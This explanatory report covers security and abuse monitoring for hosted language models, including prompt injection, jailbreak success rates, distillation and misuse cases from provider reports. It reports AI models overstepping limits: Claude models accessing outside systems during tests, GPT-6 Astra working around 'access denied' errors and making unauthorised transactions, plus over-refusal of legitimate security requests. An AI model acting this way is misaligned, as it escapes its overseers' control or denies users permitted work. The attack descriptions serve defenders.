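# Model security and abuse monitoring for organisations that build or deploy AI

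## How hosted models are used and who can attack them

A large language model is a program that takes in text, and often images or files, and produces an answer piece by piece. Training sets its weights, the numbers that make up the model and determine what it can do. Most organisations that use such a model never hold its weights. They send requests over a network to a company that runs the model on its own machines, and usually pay by the amount of text they send and receive. A model used this way is called a hosted model.

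Model security means protecting the model, access to it and the products that depend on it. Abuse monitoring means examining requests, answers and account behaviour to find use that breaks the law or the provider's rules. The two overlap because an attack on a model often looks like ordinary use.

The provider is the organisation that serves the hosted model. Some providers, such as OpenAI (GPT) and Anthropic (Claude), serve models they built. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) are also providers, because they resell other companies' models from their own data centres. A deployer puts a hosted model into its own product or internal work, such as a shop's customer-service assistant or a law firm's search tool. An end user is a person or program that uses the model through the deployer's product. Many people, including some attackers, buy access directly from a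 provider.

### The path of a request

Suppose a customer of an online shop asks the shop's assistant where a parcel is. The message goes first to the shop's own software, which has a record of the account the customer is logged into and can refuse or shorten the message. If the software accepts the message, it combines it with the shop's standing instructions to the model, and perhaps the order record, into a longer text called the prompt. It sends the prompt to the model's provider with an API key, a secret string that lets a program use the model, with the use billed to the key's owner.

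The provider checks the key and runs classifiers, which are models or rules that score a text for signs of harm. Microsoft, which resells models from OpenAI and others through its Foundry service, scores prompts and answers in real time and filters those that reach set thresholds. OpenAI can hold back the start of an answer to a user it finds suspicious while it runs further checks, and the user receives nothing if a check fails. Otherwise the answer goes back to the shop's software, which can check it again before the customer reads it.

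An assistant that can also issue refunds needs one more step. The model usually can't access the refund system directly. It returns a proposed action, called a "tool call", which the shop's software either carries out or rejects. The deployer has more control at this step than at any other, because the provider's filters check text without access to the shop's refund policy. For products that can take sensitive actions in computer security, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises developers to compare every tool call with the approved scope before it runs, and to refuse the action if the reviewer is unavailable.

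| Party | What it sees | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| End user | Its own messages and the final answers | Its own use |
| Deployer | Its users' accounts and history, full prompts and answers, every tool call its software handles, all for its own product only | A message, an answer, an action, a user |
| Provider | Prompts, answers and account behaviour across its customers, but rarely who the end user is or what happens after the answer leaves | A request, an answer, a key, a whole customer |
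| Maker of a model that a cloud company resells | Often no prompts or answers at all | Little in real time |

The last row surprises many people. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models inside its own cloud and does not make customers' prompts and answers available to OpenAI. AWS has a similar rule for Bedrock, its service for models from several makers. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores and processes any traffic it retains and does not share it with the models' makers. Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers who reached Claude through Google's Vertex cloud service provided for Anthropic to receive figures such as the volume of use, but not the content. These arrangements reassure customers with confidential data. However, if an attacker spreads work across a maker's own service and two clouds, each company sees only part of it unless the companies share information.

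### Four kinds of attack

Many adversaries use hosted models through ordinary customer accounts. They use the model against other people, for example to write phishing messages or sort through stolen files. When it refuses, they look for a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give help it was trained or configured to withhold. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. The group set AI agents to check whether security products detected its malicious software and to rebuild any that was detected until it no longer was. Anthropic found that the group's targets included more than 20 organisations. The targets of such a campaign see the phishing message but not the prompt that produced it, so if the attacker holds an account directly with the provider, only the provider can connect the two.

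Attackers also steal access to models, because access costs money and using somebody else's account helps hide who they are. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals took a company's AI keys from its software vendors and used one of them for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic suspects that they belong to the data-theft collective ShinyHunters. The owner of a stolen key gets the bill and is the first to be suspected. Other attackers use fake or shared accounts, and unauthorised reseller networks sell such access. People can also gain access to a model through a deployer's product. Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* recommends bot detection to stop users from building their own programmable service on top of the product.

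The third aim is to turn a deployed model against the business that operates it. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes a customer who manipulated a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. The usual technique is prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it in order to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. The text may come from the user, as it did at the dealership, or from an email or web page that the model processes for the user. The harm depends on what the model can access. The dealership's chatbot could only send messages, but one connected to the customer database could have given away personal records. A provider's classifier would probably not flag a friendly conversation about the price of a car, because only the dealership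 knows what the car costs.

Finally, an adversary may want the model itself. They could steal the weights and run the model without any of the provider's controls. They could also use unauthorised distillation, which means collecting a model's answers at scale, against the provider's terms, to train another model on them. Anthropic has accused operators linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, of doing this to improve Alibaba's Qwen models. According to a Reuters story on the site of the radio station WDEZ, Anthropic attributed to them more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, from over 3,500 accounts that it described as fraudulent. Traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, an average of fewer than 900 per account, which a busy commercial customer could match. Because each request may look harmless, the provider needs to examine the connections between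 accounts to find evidence of distillation.

Real operations mix these aims. The criminals with the stolen key first stole access to the model and then used it as a weapon, so the key's owner and the provider each had a chance to catch them from different signs.

### Who answers for what

A provider that serves thousands of customers can notice that forty new accounts are sending near-identical prompts, but it knows much less about what any of those accounts is for. A request to explain how malware hides itself might come from a product that trains security analysts or from someone planning a break-in. The deployer's standing instructions may state a purpose, but an attacker can write the same words. A deployer knows what its product is for and often knows a good deal about its users, such as how long they have held an account, what they have bought and whether their behaviour has recently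 changed. However, it cannot tell whether a user it has banned is doing the same thing through another company's product.

OpenAI's safety identifier partly joins these two views. The deployer attaches a stable code for the end user to each request. It makes the code by hashing an email address or user name, which scrambles it so that the code does not show the original. OpenAI can then see that a run of worrying requests came from one user without learning who that is, and the deployer can look the person up. The identifier is optional. If an organisation's requests repeatedly score as high-risk, OpenAI returns errors and sends a warning email, and if the high-risk requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to the model. With identifiers, it can block the one user instead. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, and it leaves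 the deployer to stop a blocked user from opening a new account.

The contracts put most of the remaining work on the deployer. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* the customer

- is responsible for all activity under its account, and must report promptly if it believes someone has compromised the account;
- must judge whether answers suit its purpose, including where a person should review them, and must warn its users that factual statements may be false;
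- must cooperate with reasonable requests to verify its identity and its use of the service;
- may not resell the service or use it to train competing models without approval.

Anthropic may suspend a customer because of what one of the customer's users does. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement holds the customer responsible for everything end users do through the customer's application, and forbids buying, selling or transferring API keys. AWS makes its customers responsible for their end users' inputs as well as their own. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also makes whoever builds or deploys an agent responsible for what it does through tools, browsers and connected systems. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users of OpenAI's own agent features responsible for what those agents do.

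Anthropic's policy prohibits deliberately bypassing the guardrails in its products without prior authorisation, for instance by jailbreaks or prompt injection. A careful deployer could unintentionally break this rule by attacking its own application to test whether it holds, which OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends. A deployer of Claude that plans such a test should first confirm that it has permission.

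CoSAI's framework divides the duties more evenly than the contracts do. It holds that every component of an AI system should have exactly one accountable party. In its example, prompt injection gets a chatbot to reveal personal data from a connected database. The model's maker is responsible for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud platform is responsible for the isolation that keeps the damage from spreading. The application's developer is responsible for the input checks and access limits that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach, and having an incident plan. A company that both builds and deploys the product, as in the shop example, has the duties of both developer and deployer.

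This is a sensible way to assign repairs, but it gives a deployer no claim for compensation. Anthropic, which contributed to the framework, supplies its service "as is" under its commercial terms and caps most liability at twelve months' fees. The cap does not apply to the customer's duty to defend Anthropic against third-party claims over the customer's inputs or its users' breaches of the usage policy. A deployer also can't expect to pass the blame to the software. CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026) recounts a case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed and the airline had to pay. No attacker was involved, but the same reasoning could count against a business whose chatbot has been manipulated. No maker can yet promise a model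 that ignores every injected instruction, for reasons the next section explains, so the safest assumption for a deployer is that its model will at some point follow one.

### Models with downloadable weights

Everything so far depends on the provider holding the weights. Some makers publish theirs, and anyone with suitable hardware can then download the model and run it. Requests to such a copy never pass through the maker's machines, so the maker has no traffic to monitor, no key to revoke and no account to suspend. *Silent Brothers*, a study of self-hosted models by SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, reports that these models lack the central monitoring, access controls and abuse prevention of hosted services. A banned abuser can switch to one of them, so a ban's effect depends partly on how much better the best hosted models are than the best downloadable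 ones at what the abuser wants to do.

A cloud company that hosts a downloadable model sees its traffic, as it does for any other model it hosts, but may choose to monitor it less closely. On Bedrock, AWS keeps traffic from OpenAI's models for up to 30 days when a classifier flags it, but exempts the gpt-oss models, whose weights OpenAI has published. AWS gives no reason, but it may see little point in closely policing models that customers could run themselves.

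A deployer that runs a model on its own machines can keep its prompts in-house, and no provider can suspend its access. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has proposed that a company that rents only computing power and hosts the model itself should be responsible for securing the infrastructure, choosing a model of sound origin and vetting any data it trains the model on. The company also has to supply the access checks, classifiers, records and abuse monitoring that come with a hosted service.

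Many operators have not managed the first of these. Ollama, one of the most popular programs for running models locally, ships with no authentication. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports a scan that found 12,269 copies open to the public internet, including 1,829 in the United States and 1,712 in China. Anybody could run the models at the owner's expense, and in some cases could copy weights that the owner had privately adapted. Requiring a login and closing the network port would prevent most of this. The view across thousands of customers is harder to replace. A deployer sees only one product's traffic and may never notice a campaign that sends it three or four unusual requests a week.

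## How securing a model differs from securing ordinary software

Security teams have known for decades how to close off an exposed server, but language models also have weaknesses with no standard repair. The best known is prompt injection, which many security specialists understand by comparing it to SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. In December 2025, David C warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous, because prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. David C is a technical director at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government body that advises organisations on computer security.

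### The missing boundary between data and instructions

Programs send commands to most databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website lets staff look up orders by surname. Carelessly written software inserts whatever the person typed into an SQL command and sends it to the database. An attacker can type text that ends the surname early and adds another command. The database runs the added command too, because nothing marks which part came from the attacker, and this can expose the whole database.

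Parameterised queries prevent this attack. The software sends the command with a placeholder for the surname, and the database works out what the command does. The software sends the surname separately, and the database only compares it with the surnames in its records. If the attacker sends the same text as before, the database looks for a customer whose surname is that text and finds none. This protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

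Other long-standing fixes also depend on the machine handling instructions and data differently. David C gives the example of a feature of ARM processors that tags areas of memory by purpose and enforces the separation between them.

A language model has no such difference to enforce. It receives the shop assistant's entire prompt, from the shop's instructions to the customer's message, as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and repeatedly calculates which token is likely to come next. A developer can put tags around the customer's message, and this helps, but the tags are only more tokens in the same sequence. The developer also can't stop the message from influencing the answer, because the assistant needs it to respond to the customer.

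The NCSC gives the example of a recruiter's tool that uses a model to score a CV against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV instructing the model to approve them for interview. If the model does so, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction. Developers can try to detect such sentences, train models to prioritise genuine instructions, or mark outside text more clearly. David C supports making attacks harder but is wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because attackers can rephrase them in endless ways.

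Security specialists have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone with little authority tricks into using its greater authority for them. The recruiter's tool, for example, can put a candidate forward for interview, which candidates can't do themselves. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check whose request it is carrying out. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it can't reliably make that check. Developers should therefore assume that an attacker could do anything the model's tools allow, and enforce limits in ordinary code outside the model. The NCSC advises that a job may not suit a language model if the business cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

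The account of the mechanism is hard to dispute. It rules out the kind of guarantee that parameterised queries give, but it doesn't limit how rare successful injections can become. David C concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fully fix the problem. OpenAI conceded much the same that month, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Developers have since sharply cut the success rates of many attacks, so the practical question is how much protection a low rate provides.

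### Requests whose only fault is their purpose

Unlike prompt injection, which requires an attacker to insert text that doesn't belong, much abuse of hosted models involves a valid account, a well-formed request and software that works as intended. The only fault is in what the person means to do with the answer. An intruder and a security trainer might both ask how malware hides itself, and access control would allow both requests. Banks face a similar problem when a fraudster logs in with a customer's real password, so fraud detection is probably a better guide to handling this abuse than database security.

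A user's purpose sometimes becomes clear only over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that include conversations about violence and self-harm in which typically no single message reveals a harmful intention, though the conversation as a whole can. OpenAI also ran these tests with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations.

A model can ask what a request is for. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, tends to do this earlier than previous models, sometimes before it starts work. But the user can lie in reply. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it cannot verify somewhat more readily than the earlier Claude Opus 5.

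Developers can make a model stricter, but it then also refuses more honest users. In computer security tests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports the opposite pattern. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and ambiguous security tasks at the highest rate and refused malicious requests at the lowest. Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it applies to the public service.

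When the purpose of a request is unclear from its text, knowing who sent it may help. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and computer security. Organisations must apply for Mythos, and Anthropic decides who gets it through its verification programmes. Mythos can therefore answer some questions that Fable refuses.

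### Why one passed test proves little

Most ordinary software gives the same result for the same input under the same conditions. If a programmer fixes a flaw and the test for it passes, the test will normally keep passing until someone changes the code. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so it may refuse a request on the first try and comply with the identical request on the fifth. Slightly rewording the request can also turn a refusal into compliance.

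Suppose that each attempt at an attack succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For an attack that works only 0.5% of the time, 100 attempts give

1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 0.39,

or about 39%. The attacker's chances pass one half at 139 attempts and reach 99% before 1,000. A program can send that many requests cheaply, unless the provider or deployer notices the failures and stops it.

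By the same arithmetic, a tester who tries this attack 100 times has a 61% chance of never seeing it succeed, and could easily conclude that the model is safe. The tester would need about 600 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Real attempts are not independent, which can make a large difference to success rates. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Its strong attacks on Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Independent attempts would have given about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The most likely explanation is that the model was vulnerable in some scenarios and resistant in others, where repeating an attack adds little. In the extreme case, an attack that always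 works in 5% of scenarios and never in the rest would have a 5% success rate however many times the attacker tried. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula for independent attempts gives.

Developers publish injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and, in a later article, Opus 4.8. The table's other results are for Opus 5 (July) and GPT-6 Astra (September).

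| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding task | 0% | 0% across 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen, with safeguards | – | 57.1% by the 200th | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, web browser, no safeguards | 31.5% | – | VentureBeat |
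| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's test | – | 5.5% within 15 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5, web browser | 0% in 129 scenarios | – | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's test | – | 2.0% within 15 | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's test | – | 27.0% within 15 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own test | 0.21% | – | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan's test | – | 8.5% within 15 | OpenAI |

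Anthropic has since released newer models. It found that Opus 5.5 matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test it reported, but was more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

Each company has clearly made progress. OpenAI cut the attack success rate on Gray Swan's test by more than two thirds from one model to the next. But a success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts is what independent attempts would produce if each had about a 0.6% chance of success, which is close to the rate in the worked example. OpenAI's own figure of 0.21% is lower, perhaps partly because OpenAI trained Astra to resist an automated attacker called GPT-Red and used GPT-Red again for the test.

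Opus 5 had no failures in the browser, but that result is also uncertain. With one attempt per scenario, a model with a 1% failure rate would still have about a 27% chance of getting through 129 scenarios without a failure. More attempts per scenario would make the result stronger. The result is also for Anthropic's own software, so a deployer that builds a browsing agent around the same model can't assume that its agent will do as well.

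Comparing companies is harder. VentureBeat warns against comparing Opus 4.8's 31.5% with a rival's robustness score of 0.963. The rival faced known attacks on one kind of product, while Anthropic's attacker adapted in real time across 129 browser environments. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* says that weak attacks reveal little about how susceptible a model is. Gray Swan's tests give developers some shared basis for comparison. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and American and British government institutes co-wrote a report on its large public prompt injection competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). But two companies may still run a Gray Swan test with different attacks or safeguards.

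Whether an attack succeeds depends as much on where it arrives as on which model receives it. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding task, but most of the persistent attacks succeeded when it operated a screen. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar gap, with attacks through tools and outside content succeeding more often than those typed directly into the chat. A deployer should look for results from a setting like its own product, and then test the product.

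A model can also pass one test completely and fail a similar one. OpenAI tested whether Astra would try to get around restrictions while it worked. Astra never tried to bypass a second model's refusal to approve a command, but when the software it was using returned a warning, such as an "access denied" error, it looked for a way around in 19% of runs. OpenAI cautions that seeing no failures in such tests does not establish that the model will comply with every restriction elsewhere.

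### Repairs without a line to patch

When a researcher reports a flaw in ordinary software, a programmer can often find the faulty lines, correct them and check that nothing else has broken. A model's tendency to follow injected instructions comes from billions of weights that also produce its useful behaviour, so there are no faulty lines to correct.

Developers usually address a weakness in a model by training it further. Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated attacker to generate realistic injections aimed at sensitive information, then trained its Gemini model to ignore the injected instructions and carry out the user's request. The company calls this "model hardening" and reported that it greatly reduced the attack success rate without a significant loss of performance on normal tasks. OpenAI takes a similar approach with GPT-Red. Such training doesn't remove the weakness, but unlike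 a patch to one line of code, it makes many attacks less likely to succeed, including some the developer never saw.

Retraining may also improve one behaviour while another gets worse. Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 on injection tests in coding. These comparisons don't show that one change caused the other, because successive models differ in many ways. Whatever the cause, a deployer gets all the changes at once, so it needs to repeat its own tests on each new version, even if the developer describes that version as safer.

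Deployers can't retrain a hosted model's weights in this way, but they can add written rules to the prompt. These rules can make some violations less common, but they don't reliably prevent them as rules in code can. OpenAI tested Astra on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, with and without a written policy on when to ask for the user's approval. The policy reduced unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%, but it did not reduce data leaks, which were 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it. If the payment software had blocked every transaction the user hadn't approved, there would have been no unauthorised transactions.

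Because instructions affect how a model behaves, the same model can also be safer in its maker's product than in a deployer's. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, its chat service, where the prompt includes safety instructions, than when testers accessed the model directly without such a prompt. A deployer that connects to the model directly has to write and test its own safety instructions.

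### Copying through ordinary access

A customer of an online accounting service can see what the service does, but a rival that wants to copy it still has to write its own program. With a language model, every answer is an example that a rival can train its own model to imitate. The operators whom Anthropic accused of distilling Claude for Alibaba therefore didn't need to break into Anthropic's computers.

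Copying a model through its answers is hard to distinguish from ordinary customer use. Encryption protects answers in transit, but it doesn't help when the customer receiving them is the adversary. A determined rival can also ignore the provider's ban on training competing models. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's reasoning about a related restriction. Anthropic added safeguards that made Claude Fable 5 less effective at developing such models, because the actors most willing to break its terms would otherwise benefit most. The safeguards covered tasks such as building the systems that train large models. At first Anthropic didn't tell users when the safeguards were active, but it later changed this.

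Stealing a model's weights is much closer to ordinary file theft. OpenAI protects saved versions of Astra with encryption, isolation and tighter access controls, which are familiar measures at banks and drug companies. An organisation can do all of this well and still lose much of the model's value through its public service.

### The dispute over how new this is

Sceptics can make a strong case that "AI security" is mostly ordinary security under a new name. In many known cases, such as the keys stolen from software vendors and the open Ollama servers, the attacker did not need to manipulate a model. When a manipulated chatbot can leak customer records, somebody has usually given it access to records it did not need. On this view, most recorded losses come from stolen keys, excess permissions and exposed servers, and a company should deal with these before it spends its budget on detecting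 prompt injections.

Ordinary security failures also contributed to some of the most alarming incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. A correctly isolated network, one of the oldest controls in computing, would have prevented all four incidents. Even the NCSC's remedy for prompt injection relies largely on limiting what a program may do, which security engineers recommended long before language models existed.

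The security expert Bruce Schneier takes the opposite position, that no AI agent is secure against these attacks and any AI that may encounter untrusted input is vulnerable. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted him in August 2025. Attack success rates in later system cards are much lower in several settings but still not zero everywhere, so Schneier's claim remains true if "secure" means what it means for a database with parameterised queries.

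The sceptics' case rests on individual incidents, and a count of incidents would favour attacks that people know how to recognise. A stolen key produces a surprising bill, but an assistant that sends a file to the wrong address because of an injected sentence may leave a record that looks like normal work. Anthropic's first scan, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. Anthropic found it only while assembling transcripts to share with an outside evaluator, and then widened the search to about 481 million. Specialists described SQL injection in the 1990s, but by David C's account it peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases. A small number of recorded losses from prompt injection in the early years of AI agents would fit the same pattern.

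Older security ideas explain only part of the four incidents. The network error made the access possible, but an ordinary program in the same place would not have worked out by itself how to get into a third party's systems.

Deployers benefit most from the sceptics' advice, because ordinary controls prevent the simplest attacks and limit the damage when an injection succeeds, however often that happens. The advice is less useful to providers, because someone with a paid account might abuse or copy the model without triggering any of these controls.

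### What carries over, what needs adapting and what is new

| Task | Status | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting keys and servers | Carries over | Replace stolen keys, require logins and close unused ports |
| Limiting permissions | Carries over | Give the model's tools only the access that the job needs, and enforce it outside the model |
| Guarding the weights | Carries over | Encrypt the files, isolate the machines and restrict who can copy from them |
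| Filtering input | Needs adapting | Expect filters to reduce attacks, since no list of bad phrases is complete |
| Testing | Needs adapting | Repeat each attack many times, record a success rate, and test again when the model changes |
| Fixing flaws | Needs adapting | The developer retrains the model, while the deployer adjusts instructions, permissions and checks |
| Keeping records | Needs adapting | Consider recording prompts and answers as well as logins, and look into failed tool calls, which may be early attempts at an attack |
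| Separating data from instructions | New | Assume that the model will sometimes follow text from an attacker |
| Judging purpose | New to most software teams | Look at the person, the account and the pattern of requests as well as the words |
| Preventing copying through answers | New | Look for collection at scale by customers whose individual requests appear normal |

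## What adversaries have done and what to monitor

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on how people have abused AI models. Most of these describe a few cases in detail, which helps a security team recognise a method but not judge how common it is. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) comes closest to a count, covering 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

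### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

Anthropic's automated safeguards and human investigators found the accounts. Anthropic banned others in the same period, but the study includes only accounts with enough detail to classify what the user had done. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' techniques under 14 tactics, such as gaining access or stealing data. The accounts' activity covered all 14 tactics, and the researchers recorded 13,873 observations.

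Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts: the threat the user poses, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so a zero for any one makes the whole score zero. They chose addition so that someone who builds working malware but has no known victim would still get a meaningful score. A high score therefore means that an account is worrying, even if no attack succeeded.

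Most of the accounts used AI to prepare attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used it to develop malware, and 64.7% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to another inside a victim's network.

Those 54 accounts had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and no other technique was as strong a marker of high risk. The highest-risk accounts were also three to five times as likely as the rest to use AI for certain other tasks inside a victim's systems, such as extracting stored passwords. The features that security teams often rely on were weaker predictors of risk. The number of techniques a user tried had a correlation of only 0.27 with the score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Technical skill was about as weak a predictor, and scores did not differ significantly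 between people using a chat window, a coding agent or an API key.

The scoring method probably explains some of the gap, because a user already inside a victim's network tends to score higher for impact. A monitor that looked only for lateral movement would also have missed 778 of the 832 accounts, so this marker is more useful for deciding which flagged accounts to investigate first.

One group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, scored the maximum of 100. Anthropic had disclosed the group's espionage campaign in November 2025. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, against a median of 16, but several low-risk users used more than 30. GTG-1002 differed in how it combined techniques. It connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to freely available security-testing tools and let the agent carry out many stages of the attack by itself. ATT&CK has no category for this, so a monitor built only from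 that catalogue would record the separate steps but not that an agent was combining them and carrying out many by itself.

The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also point out that requests to look up accounts on a victim's systems became 8.9% more common, while requests to build tools became 12% less common. Better detection could also explain this shift, if Anthropic's investigators had become better at spotting live intrusions. The figures are good evidence that Anthropic is catching different activity, but weaker evidence that attackers have changed what they do.

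### Two cases from Anthropic's September 2026 report

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. The cases range from a network of fake dating apps to systems for tracking dissidents. Only one, a distillation case, involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and novel, and it warns that they are not typical of misuse.

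The report includes nine influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion. Most of the content drew little or no genuine attention. Anthropic traced one operation to a French advertising agency that used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles. The politics varied with the client, but every prompt specified the same output format, exact character limits and a few internal links. That repetition would be easier to detect than political slant. Anthropic found another operation, which produced pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic, only after a tip from outside researchers.

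#### GTG-20006, an espionage group

A group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. Public reporting links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking operation. The group mainly targeted government, military and diplomatic staff in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, along with makers of drone parts. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

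The group used AI at every stage, and each stage could have left signs in two places.

| Stage | Signs at the model's provider | Signs at the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets and phishing | Requests to profile email systems, followed by automated steps to register web addresses and send emails | Scans of mail servers, and emails from newly registered addresses |
| Keeping malware hidden | A repeated cycle of checking for detection, changing the code and rebuilding it | Security updates that stop arriving |
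| Keeping access | Scheduled jobs that renew stolen access tokens | Unfamiliar devices registered to the organisation |
| Stealing data | Scripts that export whole mailboxes and sort hundreds of gigabytes of files | Bulk mailbox exports |

Anthropic does not say which sign first exposed the group. The rebuilding cycle is probably the most distinctive sign, but a company hired to test a client's defences might also ask for code that evades detection. Such a company would have much less reason to also export the mailboxes of foreign prosecutors and military colleges. Monitoring that could link these activities would have provided much stronger evidence than assessing each one separately.

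The people in the group typed little and intervened mainly to adjust the saved instructions their agents followed. A monitor that examined only messages people typed would have missed most of the operation, so it also needed to cover the agents' instructions, tool calls and results.

#### GTG-10007, a workshop for finding flaws

GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha. At least two were undergraduates. They targeted about fifty organisations, took students' personal data from an education company and gained access to a retailer's live systems.

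The group also searched for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. Its agents loaded the products' software into a decompiler, which turns a finished program back into more readable code. The agents looked for possible weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tested it on copies of the products in a lab, repeating the process until an exploit worked. Using one of these workflows, the group found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month.

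A provider could have seen thousands of decompiler requests, often in long unbroken runs, and research that continued while the operators were away. A lead agent divided work among many others. The agents reloaded saved lists of targets and stolen passwords at the start of a session. Separately, thirteen agents ran on a schedule to collect military and government material from public websites.

Legitimate researchers also decompile products, run agents overnight and test flaws in a lab, so a filter that looked at the research alone would have had to either block many of them or let GTG-10007 through. The group's purpose was clear because, during the same period, it was also trying to exploit the same kinds of equipment at government organisations in several countries, and its separate projects shared tools and infrastructure.

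### Reports from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), published in February, drew on two years of such reports and found that attackers usually combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. Some also use different companies' models at different stages. No single provider can then see the whole operation. The full February report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by non-native speakers. In August, OpenAI banned accounts tied to scam operations in the Cambodian town of Poipet, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. The scammers used fake romances and fake investments, and some posed as police.

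OpenAI's later reports concentrate on influence operations. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. The users wrote their prompts in Chinese and asked for large batches of short comments, many in English, in the voices of invented Americans. They connected through VPNs, services that hide a user's location, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from China. They also uploaded work reports describing their goals and their plans to avoid detection by social media companies. One campaign, which criticised American tariffs and technology policy, never spread beyond a single platform.

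In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported that an investigation into AI-generated posts had uncovered a fake Israeli think tank. Its audience appears to have been fairly small.

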